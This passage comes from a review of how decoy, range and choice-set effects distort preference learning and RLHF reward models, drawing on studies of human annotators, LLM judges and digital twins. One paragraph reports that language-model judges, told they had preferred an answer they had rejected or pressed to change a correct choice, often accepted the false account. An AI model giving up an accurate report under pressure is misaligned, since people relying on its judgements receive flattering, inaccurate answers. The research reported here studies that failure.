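Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake about which options a person had, using small grids and 24 cases of each kind. In the typical case, the mistake did no harm. The average loss was close to zero when the person's best option was in both the real and the assumed choice set. It was 0.23 when the learner wrongly added the best option to an otherwise correct set. When the learner added the best option and also left out some options the person had, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In such cases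 the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set, and the learner then infers the opposite of what the person wants.

They suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small, since a large set will usually contain something worse than the option the person took. That protects against the worst cases but not against the peanut error, which comes from assuming too large a set. Errors in the assumed choice set also do more harm to a learner that represents context effects. Under IIA, leaving out an option that the person saw and rejected does not change the estimated odds between the others. But if the missing option was a decoy, a context model lacks the information that would explain the choice.

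### Repairs and interventions

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to limit the effect of bias without fully modeling the person. It varies the constant for how closely choices follow utility, instead of using one value for all the data. This improved the learned rewards even when the method for detecting bias was imperfect. But it only partly corrects for a decoy. Changing the constant gives suspect choices more or less influence, but no positive value makes a 60:40 split imply equal utility.

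*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what they like. It finds that if we assume only that their average regret shrinks over time, their behaviour in general shows which action they like best in each situation, but not how the other actions compare.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer who sees only actions cannot detect some biases. Suppose two restaurants please a customer on 50% and 25% of visits, but the customer remembers one bad meal in five as good. The rates then seem to be 60% and 40%. An unbiased customer whose restaurants really do please at those rates would behave the same way, so no amount of watching their choices could tell the two customers apart.

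Intervening can help. In the model, the observer makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while one with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and stays with it. But the test can't identify a user who always recognizes failures and sometimes overlooks successes, because that user reacts to forced failures as an unbiased user would. Removing a decoy is a much gentler intervention. It can show that the decoy changed the choice, but that is already part of all three accounts of the bikes, which differ over whether it should have.

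### Evidence from outside the choices

More useful interventions change the reason that might justify a context effect and leave the rest alone.

| Case | Change to make | Meaning if the context effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Frog legs | Tell the diner at the start that the kitchen is excellent | The menu mattered as evidence of quality |
| Last apple | Have the host serve the apple | The guest minds taking it, not eating it |
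| Decoy bike | Work out for the buyer what each bike costs and weighs in daily use | The buyer was using D to fill a gap in understanding |

A learner can also ask people which of their conflicting choices they stand by. The cake guest would defend both, while a bike buyer who learns about the decoy may want to withdraw one. Such answers are evidence, but context can affect them too. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about a puzzle involving risky choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A reflective judgement is therefore stronger evidence if it stays the same when the questions are reordered and the person has heard arguments for both sides.

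Tasks with known payoffs offer a firmer standard. If someone earns a bonus for picking the gamble with the highest expected value, any effect of a decoy on their choices is by definition an error, and its size can be used to calibrate the learner. Shah and colleagues' most successful method worked this way. It assumes that people make the same mistakes in the calibration task as in the real one, which they call a strong assumption. That assumption looks especially doubtful for decoys, since the decoys Frederick and colleagues tested stopped working when wheels replaced numbers. The method also can't discover people's values, only measure their mistakes, because a fixed payoff excludes manners, loyalty and anything else the experimenter did not pay for.

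Armstrong puts most hope in the fact that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, so people must share some of the assumptions that a learner lacks. A designer could collect such judgements about a sample of context effects and correct only the effects that nearly everyone calls mistakes. Where people disagree, as they would about the rude chocolate seller, a majority vote would override anyone with a considered reason to care about the context, so the learner would do better to ask the person whose preferences it is trying to learn.

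## Human feedback for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies preference learning to text. Annotators read a prompt and two or more answers from a language model, and choose the best one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, including ones that no annotator has read, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A distortion in the annotators' choices can therefore affect answers well beyond the ones they compared.

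### Pairs, lists and sessions

When an annotator compares only two answers, there is no third answer to act as a decoy. In a list of four, a poor answer could act as one if it resembles one good answer more than another. In earlier experiments, decoys worked best when people chose from short tables of numbers, and hardly at all when they chose among films, photographs or tastes. This suggests that decoys would matter more when annotators score each answer for accuracy, clarity and length before picking a winner than when they judge each answer as a whole.

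Ratings depend on a different kind of context, since the answers an annotator has just read help set the scale. Under Parducci's range-frequency theory, a middling answer will score lower among good answers than among poor ones. The difference would be about 25 points out of 100 if the shift is as large as it was with squares. Suppose one annotator gives answer X a 50 in a session of strong answers, and another gives a worse answer Y a 60 in a session of weak ones. A learner that pools these ratings will rank Y above X. Under the theory, answers rated within a single session stay in the right order, so it is safer to compare only ratings that the same person gave close together.

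The annotator's condition may also change during a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long stretches of distressing work could shift which answers people prefer. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences would shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not average out the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no measurements.

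### A four-answer ranking split into pairs

Developers can turn a ranking of four answers into six pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to those. This does not remove a decoy's influence. Suppose answer A is long and complete, while B is short and clear but leaves something out. When annotators see only these two, they split evenly. D is a worse version of B, with a mistake and some padding, but it is still shorter than A. F is off the topic. A thousand annotators rank all four:

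| Ranking, best to worst | Annotators |
|---|---|
| B, A, D, F | 400 |
| A, B, D, F | 350 |
| B, D, A, F | 200 |
| A, D, B, F | 50 |

B is above A in 600 rankings, so D has had the same effect as the decoy in the bike example. After the split, the data contain 600 records of B beating A and 400 of A beating B, but no record that D was on the screen.

The other pairs matter too. B beats D 95% of the time and A beats D 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those two results by themselves would put B ahead of A by 1.56. The fit has to compromise between this indirect evidence and the direct comparisons. (F loses every comparison, so it does not affect the gaps between the others.)

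| Source of the pairs | B's lead, from A–B pairs only | B's lead, from all six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators saw each pair alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pairs taken from the rankings | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The first row assumes that the results against D are the same when annotators see each pair alone. B still comes out ahead by 0.25, although nobody saw three answers together and A and B are tied when compared directly. B beats D more reliably than A does partly because B and D are alike, which makes them easy to compare, but the Bradley–Terry model attributes the difference to B being better. D can therefore act something like a decoy across a dataset of pairs, even though no single pair contains all three answers.

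### Near-duplicate answers

Lists cause a different problem when several answers say nearly the same thing. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RLHF and IIA* with a single prompt asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 fuller ones. The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, telling it to look for an informative answer in 70% of cases and a concise one in 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

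The researchers trained one reward model on pairs of answers, one from each source. On new pairs it agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time, as would a model that always scored the fuller answer higher. They trained another on sets of four, each with one short answer and three full ones. This model agreed with the annotators less than 50% of the time because it tended to score the short answers higher.

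For example, 700 of 1,000 annotators might want a full answer and not care which full answer they get, while the other 300 want the short answer.

| What the annotators do | What the learner sees | Learned lead of full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from one full and one short answer | Full wins 700 to 300 | +0.85 |
| Choose the best of three full and one short | Short gets 300, each full answer gets 233 | −0.25 |
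| The same choices, with the winner paired against each loser | Short wins 900 pairs, full wins 700 | −0.25 |
| Rank all four, and the learner splits the rankings into pairs | Full wins 2,100 pairs to 900 | +0.85 |

Xu and colleagues mention that splitting choices into pairs might fix this, though it may have other flaws. In this example, it works only if annotators rank every answer. If they name only the best one, splitting reproduces the error exactly, because each vote for the short answer counts as three wins over full answers, while each vote for a full answer counts as only one win over the short one.

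More generally, Xu and colleagues proved that in a simple model with two kinds of answer, the learner scores the more popular kind too low if, in sets containing both kinds, it makes up a larger share of the answers shown than of the answers chosen. In their simulation, 60% of people preferred the first kind, and the starting language model wrote that kind 80% of the time. In mixed sets of four, about 66% of the answers were of the first kind, which is more than 60%, so the reward model favoured the second kind. With enough data, the trained language model produced almost only that kind. This failure is more likely when the starting model writes mostly what people want. It can't happen with pairs, because each kind is always half of a mixed pair.

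Some other training methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. In inclusive learning, the language model is its own reward model, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. Fitting the model to these preferences makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first idea then has a total weight of 15, against 100 for the second, so the model expresses it only 13% of the time. Longer answers usually have more equivalent wordings, so this method would favour longer answers.

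The extra answers here only divide the votes of people whose preferences are stable, as Debreu's two recordings of the same symphony do. Unlike decoys, which raise the learned reward of the answers they resemble, these near-duplicates lower it. A developer who saw IIA fail and assumed a decoy effect would therefore correct in the wrong direction. The correlated reward model that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proposed in 2025 can handle near-duplicates but not decoys.

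### Swapped answers and repeated ratings

A simple experiment could measure a decoy effect in annotation. One group of annotators would choose between answers A and B with a worse version of A also shown, and another group with a worse version of B shown. If the decoys moved an even split to 60:40 in each direction, about 95 judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were as small as 52:48, as with the wines in British shops, it would take about 2,400 per group. None of the studies of human annotators described here ran such a test, or had people rate the same text after good answers and after poor ones, so they do not measure the size of decoy, contrast or range effects in annotation. They do show how firmly annotators hold their preferences.

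In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. People failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

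The experiment shows that people will defend an answer they did not choose. The swap happened after they had chosen, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. It also overstates how many people noticed nothing. The page showed one answer without its original label, so people had to remember the other. Even so, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including some who never objected at the time. Wu did not test whether people would make the same choice again, which matters more for a reward model.

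Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, by randomly swapping labels in a public dataset of human preferences. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model required 33%. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If 70% of people prefer one answer and a fifth of the labels are swapped, that answer still wins 62% of the time, so the estimated score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49 but the order stays the same.

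Context effects would mostly reverse close comparisons rather than random ones. Wu's most relevant test is therefore the one that swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, which nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm. But swapping every close pair is far more severe than a plausible decoy effect. A decoy that moves an even split to 60:40 changes one label in ten. If 30% of the pairs were close and all of them came from lists with such a decoy, 3% of all labels would change.

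Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels do not reflect any preference. They looked for cases in which the same annotator had rated the same or similar material twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such cases. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

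The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM. They judged that 25 reflected no attitude, 14 reflected preferences that people had constructed on the spot, and only one reflected a genuine preference that had not yet settled. But they selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so these proportions can't be generalized to all labels. Context could also explain some of the cases. An annotator might rate a greeting 100 after several useless answers and 10 after several impressive ones, as range-frequency theory predicts, without changing their opinion of greetings. Comparing the answers that came just before each rating would help test this.

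In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased toward leniency. But the scale may explain part of this link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour people who use the top of the scale, whether or not they judge harm better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

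### When a model judges the answers

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and it is easy to change the choice set these models judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers at a time. They kept A and B and replaced the third answer, C, with D. The table shows how often the order of A and B reversed.

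| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

These reversals may not be decoy effects. The researchers do not report how often the order reverses when a judge sees the same three answers twice, so some of the reversals may be random. The same judges were also inconsistent without a third answer, giving circular preferences in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases when they compared answers two at a time. Neither C nor D was designed to be worse than only one of A and B, so the test can't show whether judges move toward the answer that a decoy resembles. However, reversals were more common when the third answer came first, which suggests that what a judge reads before A and B affects how it ranks them.

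Scoring answers one at a time removes the choice set. In their main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of paired comparisons but only 9% of separate scorings. Separate scores may be steadier partly because they are coarser. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, 85% to 93% of separate scores were ties, compared with 2% to 7% of paired judgements. But in a test where answers broke some of the instructions, separate scoring still reliably identified the better answer, while paired judgements became much less accurate once the worse answer sounded confident.

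The conversation so far is also context for a model judge. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the earlier choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Openly pressing models to change a correctly reported choice was much more effective, with a median acceptance rate of 91% across 13 models.

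### Decoy tests on language models

A model judge could bring decoy effects into the training data even if human annotators had none. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier generation of models for these effects with a version of the 1982 experiment. The models chose among frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. The table shows how many percentage points the target gained when the researchers added a decoy. The averages in the last column cancel any general attraction to expensive or cheap products.

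| Model | Expensive target | Cheaper target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −15 | −17 | −16 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003) | −2 | +8 | +3 |
| T5 | +2 | −15 | −7 |
| Flan-T5 | −18 | +20 | +1 |
| Mistral | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +24 | −3 | +11 |
| GPT-4 | +38 | +5 | +22 |

GPT-3, T5 and Mistral were trained only to continue text. Developers further trained versions of these models, GPT-3.5, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, to follow instructions, and also used human feedback for GPT-3.5. These versions have higher average bias scores than the originals, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that such training introduces or amplifies human-like biases.

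The evidence for decoys is weaker. GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option. Because the researchers used every order, this bias alone would make the target win half the time among two options and a third of the time among three, a drop of 17 points. GPT-3's scores almost exactly match these figures. The rise from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 therefore mostly reflects the loss of this bias, and Flan-T5 shows no average decoy effect. Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4 provide more convincing evidence. GPT-4's average gain was about three times the 7 points that Huber and colleagues found in people, but the researchers had no untuned version of GPT-4 for comparison, so its result doesn't identify the cause. The models may have learned the effect from human choices or from the many texts that describe decoy experiments.

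### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that uses a particular person's earlier answers to respond as that person would. If twins showed the same context effects as their human counterparts, researchers could test annotation formats on them cheaply. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, each built from answers to over 500 questions. It reports that the twins reproduced most of the classic effects it tested, with some exceptions. For example, people's estimates usually drift toward a number they have just seen, but when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54, so there was no drift to measure.

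*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put the same twins through a harder test. It describes the earlier result less favourably, saying that the twins replicated only about half the effects found in people. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20. On a closeness scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.75, the same language model with no personal information scored 0.73, and random answers scored 0.63. Replacing GPT-4.1 with other models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not significantly improve the results.

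Published work had found that reminding people about accuracy makes them more selective about sharing true rather than false political headlines. In one of the new studies, Peng and colleagues repeated this with entertainment news. The reminders did not make people more selective, but they did make the twins more selective, as the published work would predict. This suggests a risk for research on decoys. The attraction effect is also famous, so a twin might show the textbook version of it in a setting where real annotators would show none.

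Twins can also err in the other direction. Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among five ways in which twins distort human behaviour, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) finds that twins made decisions more like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory than like people. If Howes and colleagues are right about why decoys affect people, a decoy should not affect a twin that calculates every option's value exactly. Because twins could overstate or understate context effects, a developer who wants to know how an annotation format affects people has to test it on people.

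### Changing how annotators answer

Developers can also design the annotation task so that people's choices fit the learner's model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a simulated driving task in which a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short paths, and the researchers tried to steer them toward judging by total reward or by regret, which favours good decisions even if the path ends before their rewards arrive.

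The baseline question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by total reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. Other groups saw each path's total reward or regret on the screen, or learned to calculate it. The table compares each group with one that received no such help.

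| Change | Intended model | People in the group | Choices closer to that model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Train people | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Train people, then use a new task | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| Reword the question | Total reward | 9 | Slightly | Better |
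| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Choices that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by total reward followed the total-reward model closely, but the learner did worse with their choices. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, because a learner cannot always identify the reward function from choices that follow it. In another experiment, where tunnels moved the vehicle at random, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging significantly moved people toward the regret model instead. The groups in the practical tests were small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves rather than with a statistical test.

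These instructions would do little for ordinary chatbot training, because the ways of judging differ mainly when people compare sequences of actions. But the same approach could address context effects in text. Showing two answers at a time removes the decoy from the screen, and varying the other answers in a list balances the decoys' influence. For ratings, including a few fixed reference answers in every session would give annotators a common scale and show whether anyone's scores had drifted. Each change could have side effects, as the tunnel experiment shows, so a developer should keep some annotators on the old format and compare the two groups' judgments of the same answers.
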